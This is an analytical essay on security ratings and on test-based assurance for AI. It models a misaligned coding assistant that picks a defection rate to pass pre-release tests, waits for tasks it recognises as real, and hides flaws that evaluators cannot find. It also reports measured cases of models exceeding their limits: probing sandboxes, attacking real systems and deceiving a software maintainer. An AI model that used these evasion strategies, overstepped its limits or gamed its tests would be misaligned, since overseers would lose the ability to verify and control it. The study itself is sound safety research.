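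AI developers have since used RAND's scale to match security to what a model can do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security in line with level 2 for models that could substantially help someone build chemical or biological weapons, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The recommended levels depend on how much harm a stolen model could cause and require no estimate of how often thieves will try to steal it.

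Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, which rates the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low and combines this rating with the severity of the attack's effects to give a risk value. One permitted method of rating feasibility uses the five factors of attack potential, which analysts enter for each attack path in modelling software such as No Magic's. Another is based only on where the attacker must be, so an attack over the internet is rated high and one that requires physical contact with the car is rated very low.

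The two methods can give the same attack opposite ratings. Suppose an internet attack would take several experts more than six months. The first method gives it 19 points for time and 8 for expertise, and that total of 27 is already enough for a rating of very low feasibility. The second method rates its feasibility as high. Feasibility also replaces the likelihood used in an ordinary risk calculation, though the two can differ. An easy attack may never happen if nobody would gain from it, and a state may spend years on a very hard one.

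### Assuming that the attack happens

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker, called the design basis threat, and require operators to defend against it. The public version of the US rule includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, automatic weapons, explosives, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and equipment are secret. This rule is one way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the risk of sabotage, which its numerical safety goals don't cover.

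Engineers often evaluate physical protection with a formula developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States:

risk = P_A × (1 − P_I × P_N) × C,

where P_A is the probability of an attack, P_I the probability that guards interrupt it in time, P_N the probability that they then defeat the attackers, and C the consequence. If nobody can estimate P_A, analysts set it to 1. The result is a conditional risk, meaning the risk given that an attack takes place.

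Suppose sensors raise the alarm at the fence 95 percent of the time. The attackers then need eight minutes to reach the reactor's vital equipment, and the guards need five minutes to intercept them. The guards win 90 percent of the fights. They therefore stop 85.5 percent of attacks (0.95 × 0.9), and the other 14.5 percent succeed. If explosives let the attackers reach the equipment in four minutes, the guards arrive too late and the attack always succeeds. The 14.5 percent applies only to attackers with the specified tools, just as an attack potential score applies only to a specified attack.

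The formula is useful because operators can test its terms. US plants undergo mock assaults at least every three years, and inspectors can use these to learn whether alarms and guards perform as planned. But the exercises provide little statistical evidence. By the 3/n rule, even sixty successful defences in a row would only lower the 95 percent upper limit on the attackers' chance of success to about 5 percent. That limit also assumes that mock assaults resemble real ones, but the guards know beforehand that an exercise is coming.

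A conditional risk, like the value of a security game, is not enough to determine whether a plant meets an annual target. If attacks have a 14.5 percent chance of success, one attack per century gives about one successful attack in 690 years, which is far more frequent than the limit of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. One attack per 10,000 years gives about one success in 69,000 years, well within the limit. The regulator instead decides which attackers the plant must be able to stop. That decision is partly political and can change quickly. The Commission strengthened the design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the plants were no weaker than before.

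### Ratings expire

A rating can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. When researchers invent an attack, the time and skill this took count towards its score. After some years, other people can use the technique without having to invent it. European certification bodies therefore decide when an attack is "mature", after which evaluators give no points for its original development. In Thiebeauld's example, time and expertise for identification contribute eight points. Removing all eight would lower the total from 26 to 18 and the card's rating from Moderate to Basic resistance. The actual drop would usually be smaller, because an attacker still has to adapt the technique to the particular card.

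CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, said that smart cards need their own table partly because attacks advance quickly, and added that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. The tables also change. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the version that the EU's certification scheme uses, received a second edition in December 2025.

Regular reassessment is a reasonable answer to this problem if someone can replace or update the products. Banks typically replace their cards every few years. The Joint Interpretation Library therefore suggests three to five years as a cautious limit, beyond which an attack is too slow to be practical because the card generation has usually changed. Equipment that stays in a factory for decades has no such limit. Any tool that lets an amateur do an expert's work, such as a published program or an AI system, also lowers many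 scores at once.

### Would two laboratories agree?

According to the official Common Criteria guidance, part of the evaluation process depends on who carries it out. Evaluators notice some potential flaws simply because a document reminds them of a similar product. The guidance calls this method "not reproducible in approach", although evaluators must record what they find.

The scoring is also open to interpretation, as the method's worked example shows. Users of a system choose a numeric code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. This leaves at least 5,026 possible codes, and an attacker who can try 60 an hour needs about 42 hours on average. The guide describes access as "easy" and gives the attack a total of 1. But in its table, a time between a day and a week scores 1 and easy access scores another 1, for a total of 2. A strict evaluator could object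 that 42 hours at a terminal is more than the one day that "easy" allows, so access should score 4 and the total should be 5. The guide also describes the attack as below Basic, although its table of bands starts Basic at 0.

None of this changes the result in the example, because the product fails at every total from 0 to 9. Because the bands are wide, many such differences don't change the rating. But the smart card, at 26 points, is only two points above the boundary between levels 3 and 4, and a disagreement over whether exploitation needs a proficient attacker or a layman is enough to move it across that boundary.

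For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library gives longer definitions, which leave less room for disagreement. For example, an expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones, while a proficient attacker can only follow instructions and adjust settings. The laboratory must justify its scores, and the developer may challenge them. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This procedure guarantees one official score, but it does not show that a second laboratory would have reached the same score independently. The developer also has an interest in arguing for a higher score.

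Limited testing time also affects the result. The guide suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at level 5. If an attack would take longer, evaluators may estimate the remaining time from their measurements. They also often estimate the effort of exploitation instead of carrying it out in full. These estimates are sensible, since a laboratory cannot spend a year on every attack, but a score of "more than a month" may be an extrapolation.

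### Flaws that nobody has found

An attack potential score describes the easiest attack the evaluators know of. If a much easier attack exists, the rating is already wrong at certification.

High-level certification has missed flaws in widely used chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated encryption keys with a hidden pattern. An attacker could calculate some of the secret keys from the matching public keys, without physical access to the chip. The flaw affected certified products and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described a different flaw in Infineon's chips that lets an attacker with physical access extract a key by measuring electromagnetic signals. By his count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at level 4 or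 5.

Those 80 evaluations were not independent, because the products shared the same code, and evaluators used similar methods and may have relied on earlier results. Whatever made one evaluation miss the flaw probably made others miss it too. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem, but good evidence that repeated certification adds less assurance than the number of certificates suggests.

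Two cases do not give a failure rate for certified products. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many products had faced serious attacks after certification, and their count of failures would miss flaws that criminals or intelligence agencies keep secret. Defenders of certification can also argue that evaluation removes many easier attacks before a product is sold. Even in the second case, the attacker needed laboratory equipment and physical access to the device. The rating is evidence about known methods of attack, but it does not set a limit on what an attacker could discover.

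Scores can also mislead when weaknesses combine. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit.

### From required effort to likelihood

Supporters of capability ratings leave it to the buyer to estimate how likely an attack is, since the buyer knows what the product protects and who might want it. This is reasonable, because the same chip may protect a bus ticket or a passport. But the buyer then faces the difficulty of making that estimate, which the laboratory avoided.

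The points do not measure how many people have each capability or what they want, so no fixed formula can convert them into an attack frequency. Suppose 1,000 groups could mount a Moderate attack on a product, ten could mount a High one, and each capable group tries once every ten years. A product that falls to a Moderate attack would suffer 100 successful attacks a year, and one that falls only to a High attack would suffer one, so moving up a band would cut the frequency a hundredfold. But if only the ten most capable groups were interested in the product, it would suffer one successful attack a year with either rating.

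A similar limit applies to arguments that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a certain harm. If such an argument is sound, a regulator does not need to know how often the model would try. Once the model can cause the harm, the argument gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

### Can security levels be joined to safety levels?

*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) warns that there is no simple match between security levels and safety integrity levels, although both often run from 1 to 4. A safety integrity level limits how often a function may fail, while a security level under IEC 62443 describes the attacker that the protection is meant to stop.

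A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 nevertheless included an example that derived a security level from a risk score. Analysts rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplied them to get a risk R. The required security level was then

R/4 − 1/4, rounded down, with a maximum of 4.

A likely attack with major impact scores 4 × 4, or 16, which gives level 3. A likely attack with critical impact scores 4 × 5, or 20, which gives level 4. Scores from 1 to 4 give level 0, which means no protection.

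Braband, who works at Siemens, called the approach unjustified and dangerous. The numbers 1 to 5 only rank the categories, so a "likely" event (4) is not necessarily twice as likely as an "unlikely" one (2). In schemes of this type, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The draft also gave one level where the standard requires seven, and it did not explain why a given reduction in risk should correspond to a given type of attacker. These objections are convincing. The first also applies, though less strongly, to attack potential, where evaluators add points although nobody has shown that, say, a month of work and specialised equipment are equally large obstacles.

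Braband proposed keeping the risk matrix but using it only to check whether the protection is sufficient. Analysts start with level 1 in all seven groups and examine each attack scenario. If a scenario remains unacceptable because of weak user identification, they raise the level for that group and assess all the scenarios again. This preserves the meaning of the levels, but someone must still judge whether an attack is "likely" or "unlikely".

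The railway paper proposes a more modest connection between safety and security, in which every safety-related signalling system meets all 41 requirements of security level 1. This works because level 1 covers operator mistakes and foreseeable misuse, which safety engineers already have to consider. More than half of the requirements are already in railway safety standards, and good practice usually covers about another quarter. The proposal offers no way to match higher safety levels with more capable attackers.

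IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. In *IEC TR 63069*, a mailing-list discussion named after that report, one contributor considered a security function protecting a safety function of level 3. The security software would then need the development rating IEC 61508 prescribes for that level, but the contributor found it unclear what objective properties this rating guarantees in software. As with other design faults, a rigorous development process does not establish a failure rate, and here an attacker is also looking for the faults.

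The more recent *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) applies a draft European standard, prEN 50742, to wireless links between machines. The standard's "safety-related security levels" depend on what could happen if someone corrupted the data, with level 0 for systems that are isolated or have no effect on safety. At level 1, each message on the wireless link carries a four-byte authentication code, which the receiver checks before acting on it.

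Such a code has 2³² possible values, so a message with a random code passes the check about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If interference produced one such message an hour, the receiver would accept a false one about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, well below the limits for the highest safety integrity level. An attacker who could send 1,000 forged messages a second would succeed about 8 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 50 days on average, unless the receiver limited the number of attempts. The code is equally strong in both cases, but its failure rate is 3.6 million times higher under attack because the attacker decides how often to try.

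## Can a misaligned model that chooses when to misbehave have a failure rate?

An AI model tested before release may be an adversary that can decide how often to misbehave. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use simple games to work out what a clean test record shows about such a model.

Their example is a coding assistant. On each task it either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security hole. The company releases the assistant only if it sees no defections in 1,000 tests. People then use it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant always complies, and the company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

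### A rate the assistant does not choose

Suppose a misaligned assistant misbehaves on a fixed 1 percent of tasks, independently each time. It passes a set of 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, whereas an aligned assistant always passes. If the odds that the assistant is misaligned were even before testing, a clean record lowers them to about 1 in 23,000.

This is ordinary reliability testing, and it depends on the 1 percent figure. An assistant that defected once in 100,000 tasks would pass 99 percent of the time. The company has no data for setting that figure, and a strategic assistant would choose its rate with the tests in mind.

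This can happen without an AI system planning it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from copying themselves too fast. They checked the organisms' speed in certain test episodes, and the organisms evolved to copy themselves fast in every episode except the tests.

### A rate the assistant chooses

Now suppose the assistant cannot tell tests from use, so it must defect with the same probability p in both. It values each defection in use at 1. Complying in use is worth 0 to it, the same as not being released. Its expected payoff per planned use is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of defecting:

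(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p.

A higher p increases the assistant's expected gain from each use but makes release less likely. Its overall expected gain is highest at p = 1/1,001, where the derivative, (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ × (1 − 1,001p), is zero. At that rate, the assistant passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it passes, it defects about ten times in 10,000 uses.

If half of 2,000 assistants are misaligned, all 1,000 aligned ones will pass the tests, and so will about 368 misaligned ones. The probability that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned is therefore 368/1,368, or about 27 percent. More tests hardly change this probability.

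| Tests | Rate the assistant chooses | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 39% | 28% | 909 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 37% | 27% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 | 37% | 27% | 0.1 |

With n tests, the assistant chooses a rate of 1/(n + 1), and its chance of passing quickly approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows. Extra tests therefore make a misaligned assistant defect less often without making the company more confident that the assistant is aligned.

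If the company counts an assistant that fails the tests as doing no harm, 1 in 1,001 is also the worst defection rate for the company. At that rate, a misaligned assistant causes 0.37 × 10, or 3.7, defections on average. A fixed rate of 1 percent would cause only 0.004, because the tests would almost always catch the assistant, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause 0.1. The limit of 3.7 holds whatever the assistant's goals are, as long as it cannot tell tests from use.

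Real models may be able to keep to such a rate. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can take an action at a very low rate when given that rate, but do so less reliably when they have to work it out themselves.

### What complying is worth to the assistant

The 27 percent figure assumes that the assistant is exactly indifferent between complying in use and not being released. If complying in use is worth u, the best rate becomes

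p = 1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1,000/1,001),

or zero if this is negative. The table shows how sensitive the result is.

| Value of complying in use (u) | Rate the assistant chooses | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 12% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
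| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 38% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The assistant stops defecting when u exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If it raises its rate from zero to a tiny amount ε, it gains ε × (1 − u) per use, but it also adds a chance of about 1,000ε of failing the tests and losing u per use. Above that threshold, the expected loss is larger than the gain. In the last row, the tests have made the assistant harmless without giving the company any information about its aims, so the probability of misalignment is a poor measure of risk here.

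The underlying analysis is by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. They focus on an AI that would rather not be released than comply in use. If a defection in use is worth R to it and complying costs it 1, it complies with probability

(n/(n + 1)) × (R/(R + 1)).

The AI never complies more often than R/(R + 1), however many tests it faces, because above that rate it would lose by being released. More tests therefore always make it more likely to fail. If R is 9, for example, the AI complies at most 90 percent of the time. It has a 13 percent chance of passing ten tests, but about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a hundred.

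So the 27 percent holds only at the boundary, where u is zero. Enough tests will almost certainly catch an AI that dislikes complying at all, and will stop one that gains anything from complying from defecting. But the number of tests needed may be very large when u is close to zero, and the company does not know u.

Chen and colleagues also consider a developer who tolerates some failures and commits to releasing any AI that complies in just under 90 percent of a large number of tests. The misaligned AI with R = 9 will then comply slightly more often than the cutoff requires and almost certainly be released. The cutoff gives the AI a predictable failure rate, and it can benefit the developer if the AI's good work is valuable enough to outweigh its defections. But the developer must be able to commit to the cutoff. If the developer would gain from releasing even a misaligned AI, it will be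 tempted to release the AI whatever the tests show, and an AI that expects this has no reason to comply.

### Why the assistant has to be unable to tell

In game theory, an agent has "imperfect recall" if it cannot tell whether it has already faced the same choice. A developer can impose this on an AI by running fresh copies with identical memories in tests that look like real tasks.

A strategic AI with perfect recall may have no reason to misbehave at a fixed rate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that a single agent with perfect recall never does better by randomising, whereas one with imperfect recall may have to randomise. In the game with 1,000 tests, an assistant that always complies gains nothing, and one that always defects is never released. The assistant can pass and still defect in use only by mixing the two. The rate of 1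 in 1,001 therefore depends on the test procedure as much as on the assistant.

If the assistant can always tell when it is being tested, it complies during tests and defects on all 10,000 real tasks. The company's estimate stays at 50 percent no matter how many tests the assistant passes. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

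Tests can still show that such an assistant has a skill, because it can hide skills but cannot fake them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a general framework on this asymmetry for AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. The paper is preliminary, and its stylised examples include a capable agent pretending to be less capable.

A developer might instead let the AI remember its tests but choose the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this can work almost as well if the developer can commit to the number drawn. Without that commitment, the tests are useless. At some point in the sequence, the misaligned AI's best plan is to defect with certainty, and a developer who knows this and seriously doubts the AI's alignment will not release it then, even if the draw requires it.

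### An assistant that can sometimes tell

Real tests are likely to fall between these extremes. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees proof of whether it is in a test or in use, and otherwise learns nothing about this from the task. It complies when it knows it is in a test and defects when it knows it is in use, but the choice is harder when it has no proof.

Suppose the assistant can never identify a test as a test, but can recognize a share q of real tasks as real. If it is indifferent between complying in use and not being released, its best probability of complying when it has no proof either way is 1,000/(1,001 × (1 − q)), capped at 1. This probability reaches 1 when q is 1/1,001. If the assistant can recognize even one real task in a thousand, it can therefore comply on everything else, pass every test and wait, like the patient attackers in Brown and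 Cox's examples. At q = 1 percent, it always passes and then defects about 100 times.

Once the assistant is waiting for a task that reveals it isn't being tested, more tests don't help and can make things worse. They make it riskier to defect without proof, so waiting becomes worthwhile even when revealing tasks are rarer. With 100,000 tests, waiting is worthwhile even if just 1 in 100,001 tasks is revealing.

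An assistant has less reason to wait if it loses something by complying. When that loss equals its gain from defecting, it waits only if it can recognize at least slightly more than half of real tasks as real. Below that share, enough tests will still catch it.

The opposite case is less damaging. Suppose the assistant can never be sure that a task is real but can recognize 99 percent of tests. It complies on those, so it risks being caught on only about ten of the 1,000 tests. It defects on 10 percent of the tasks it can't recognize as tests. Its overall defection rate in the tests is still 1 in 1,001 and it still passes 37 percent of the time, but it then defects about 1,000 times in 10,000 uses. More tests do help in this case. With 100,000 tests, about 1,000 would look like real tasks, and the assistant would have to cut its defections to about ten in 10,000 uses to keep the same chance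 of passing.

### When the limit from clean tests survives

The 3/n limit on an ordinary program's failure rate after n independent tests without a failure also holds for a strategic model that cannot tell tests from use. A model that misbehaves on more than 0.3 percent of inputs has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests, whatever its reason for choosing that rate.

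A strategic model, however, tends to take advantage of the failure rate the limit allows. A relay with a clean record may have a true failure rate far below the limit, but the indifferent assistant picks 0.1 percent, a third of the limit. If the company runs more tests, the limit falls and the assistant lowers its failure rate with it.

When the model has partial information, the limit weakens by a calculable factor. If every kind of input that occurs in use occurs at least 1/k as often in the tests, the model's defection rate in use is at most k times its rate in the tests. In the example where the model can recognize 99 percent of tests, k is 100, so 1,000 clean tests limit the rate in use only to about 30 percent. The tests give no limit for inputs that occur only in use, as with a program whose operational profile changes.

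Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition for catching a misaligned AI that would rather not be released than comply. The AI may get noisy signals about whether it is being tested or used. If each signal appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, the developer will almost certainly see the AI defect given enough tests, even if the signals are fairly accurate. The condition fails if any signal can appear only in use.

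*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests can bound compliance within the tested conditions but do not measure behaviour outside them. Harsher tests do not necessarily help, according to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026). If the model can still recognise them, its failures may move to the conditions that distinguish use from testing.

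### Misbehaviour that evaluators do not recognise

In the games so far, the company recognises every defection. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which serves the misaligned assistant's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. For example, the assistant might write a security hole that no evaluator can find. Because evaluators cannot tell pretending from complying, a misaligned assistant never truly complies.

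Suppose u in the earlier formula now stands for the value of pretending, and is 0.2, compared with 1 for an open defection. Since 0.2 is far above 0.001, the assistant never defects openly, and it passes every test. If damage is proportional to what the assistant gains, pretending on all 10,000 tasks does as much damage as 2,000 open defections. The limit from clean tests still holds, but only for defections the evaluators would have noticed.

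Honest mistakes also make the tests less informative. Suppose an aligned assistant accidentally writes a security hole in one task out of 1,000. It passes all 1,000 tests 37 percent of the time, just like the indifferent misaligned assistant, so a clean record doesn't help distinguish them. If a company tolerates a few mistakes to avoid rejecting good assistants, a misaligned one can also defect a few times in the tests and still pass.

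### The same rate can hide very different losses

A limit on the defection rate does not limit the harm if the model chooses when to defect. Suppose one task in 1,000, both in the tests and in use, involves a critical system, where a security hole does 1,000 times as much damage as elsewhere. An assistant that defects only on these tasks can do so on practically all of them and still have an overall defection rate of about 1 in 1,001. As before, it passes the tests 37 percent of the time and defects ten times in use.

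If the assistant spread those ten defections at random, the expected damage would be about 20 times that of an ordinary security hole. Concentrating them on critical systems raises the damage to 10,000 times that of an ordinary hole. The loss is 500 times greater at the same defection rate, and the assistant never has to detect whether it is in a test.

The company can respond by adding 1,000 tests on critical tasks to the ordinary ones. This would push the assistant's rate of misbehavior on critical tasks down to about 1 in 1,000. But the company has to know which tasks the assistant considers worth the risk and make fake critical systems that look real.

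A single defection may also be enough for the model's purpose. Suppose the assistant gains only from its first defection in use, perhaps because the company then withdraws it. It now wants to pass the tests and defect at least once in 10,000 uses, so it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

The assistant's best rate is about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, it has a 79 percent chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a 91 percent chance of defecting at least once in use. The overall chance of a harmful defection in use is 72 percent, compared with 37 percent for the assistant that chose 1 in 1,001. A company worried about a single disaster therefore faces almost twice the risk, even though the defection rate is four times lower. To bring the chance below 4 percent, the company would need 100,000 tests, ten times the number of planned uses.

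### A rate of what?

The figure of 1 in 1,001 is one misaligned model's defection rate per input, the kind of rate that a per-demand target would limit. In the game, this rate does not depend on how many people use the assistant, so doubling the number of uses would double the number of defections.

If the company runs 1,000 copies of the model, either all of them are misaligned or none are, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate trials of whether the model is misaligned. A clean record for one copy is as much evidence about the rest as about that copy. Individual defections may not be independent either. Chen and colleagues note that information shared between episodes can help an AI coordinate with its other copies.

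The 50 percent probability of misalignment could be a frequency only across training runs. The company would release 1,368 of the 2,000 imaginary assistants, with an average defection rate of about 1 in 3,700. No assistant has this rate, since about 73 percent never defect and the rest defect once in 1,001 tasks. A regulator who set a limit of 1 in 3,000 and checked only the average would approve the whole group, even though more than a quarter of the assistants defect at about three times the limit.

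Nobody has trained thousands of comparable models and counted the misaligned ones, so for now the 50 percent can only be a degree of belief. Training runs are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer reuses data and methods. Suppose a flaw in the method makes every assistant misaligned, and the developer trains a new one whenever one fails. If each chooses a rate of 1 in 1,001, the developer will need fewer than three attempts on average to get one that passes. Chen and colleagues leave retraining to later work but point out that a misaligned AI may be less inclined to comply if it expects a successor with similar aims to get another chance.

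### How realistic are the games?

Kovařík and colleagues present their games as illustrations, not accurate descriptions. The games leave out the cost of testing, for example, and treat harmful actions as either recognisable or not. In the game where tests and use are indistinguishable, a large enough test set can make the harm from a misaligned AI as small as anyone likes. The researchers warn against drawing that conclusion in general, because it does not hold if the AI can cause harm unnoticed or is sometimes sure that it is in use.

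Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI sticks to the plan that looks best before the tests begin. An AI with imperfect recall might not, because depending on how it forms beliefs about where it is, it may want to change its plan partway through. Its rate would then differ from the one calculated here. They add that their scheme suits only tasks that developers can simulate convincingly and judge reliably, and that matter to the AI only when they are real. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but a long business plan is much harder to check or simulate.

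Kovařík and colleagues address the objection that researchers should wait for stronger evidence that AI systems scheme. They reply that scheming might go unnoticed and that defences take time to develop, so some early work is worthwhile. This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of risk. Measurements of how often current models recognise tests now provide some of the missing evidence.

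Kovařík and colleagues consider two claims made by others speculative. The first is that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from use. The waiting example shows how hard that would be. The second is that developers will detect scheming by examining a model's internal workings. An advanced AI might know about these examinations and make the results less informative, although Kovařík and colleagues concede that this may be harder than fooling an ordinary test.

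The opposite view is that testing will fail for AI systems far more capable than humans, so work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík himself has some sympathy with this view. A more capable AI would probably notice more of the differences between tests and real use. But more capable AI could also help developers build more realistic tests, and nobody yet knows whether AI's ability to detect tests or the realism of tests will improve faster.

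## What do misbehaviour rates measured on current models show?

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have measured how often AI models take unauthorised actions or hide what they are doing. They usually report the share of test runs in which this happens. A run is one attempt at one task and may last minutes or more than a day, so these rates do not convert directly into failures per hour.

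### Fewer covert actions, more awareness of tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

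Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. In an experimental run, evaluation awareness (signs in a model's written reasoning that it thinks it is being tested) rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers found that this awareness makes covert actions less likely.

As a rough calculation, suppose that o3's awareness rose by the same amount, that it never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and that the training changed nothing else. Its rate of covert action would have fallen only from 13 to about 10.5 percent. A fall to 0.4 percent would require o3 to recognise about 97 percent of the tests. The awareness that models put into words is therefore too rare to explain most of the fall, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. If o3 did recognise 97 percent of tests and no real tasks, its rate in real use would still be about 13 percent.

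### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, one model tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

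Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent, but the models differed widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. At the rates in the table, AISI would have expected about 26 affected runs if it had used only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall figure of 8.2 percent therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

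The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

These figures cover only attempts at one challenge, on two simulated networks, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but according to OpenAI it did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

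### Two models that change places

AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests by taking an action that was prohibited or outside the task's scope, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

In September 2026, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, again with the cyber filters off. In a full simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that others rely on. OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Sol going beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never doing so, according to OpenAI's finding quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts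 Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket.

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 122 runs | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% | – |
| AISI, simulation | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, cybersecurity tests | Attempting to cheat | 12.6% | – |
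| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

A regulator who allowed misbehaviour in at most 10 percent of runs would approve Sol and reject Astra based on AISI's simulation, but do the reverse based on OpenAI's test. Both results may be accurate. Completing an attack takes skill, so a more capable model could have a higher misbehaviour rate in AISI's simulation without being any more likely to attempt one. Astra may also stay within limits that a prompt states clearly but overstep those it has to infer.

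OpenAI maintains in its system card that Astra is the better aligned of the two models. Part of its evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 items from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI also reports fewer misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Such tests come closer to an operational profile than a challenge designed to tempt the model, but OpenAI's staff may use Codex differently from its customers.

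### How much a small change matters

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic then tested a range of models in three simulated scenarios:

- a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope
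- technical work that a model could not finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs
- a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The table shows, for five of the models, the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, tried to leave the sandbox, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

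| Model | Hacking exercise | Sandbox | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A single number per model would not summarise these results, because Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise and far worse in the sandbox. The two versions of Mythos also differ so much that a rate measured on one is of little use for the other.

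Small changes within a scenario also shifted the rates. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's incident from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69 percent of replays. The rate fell to 23 percent when that system carried a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firmer note from the operator.

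A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, and Anthropic does not know how often conditions like those in its hacking exercise arise in deployment. Mythos 5's 82 percent rate adds 8 × 10⁻⁴ to its failure rate per task if they arise in one task in a thousand, but only 8 × 10⁻⁷ if they arise in one in a million. Anthropic also warns that the rate would probably be lower in a fixed environment, because the automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour.

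### Awareness can push the rate either way

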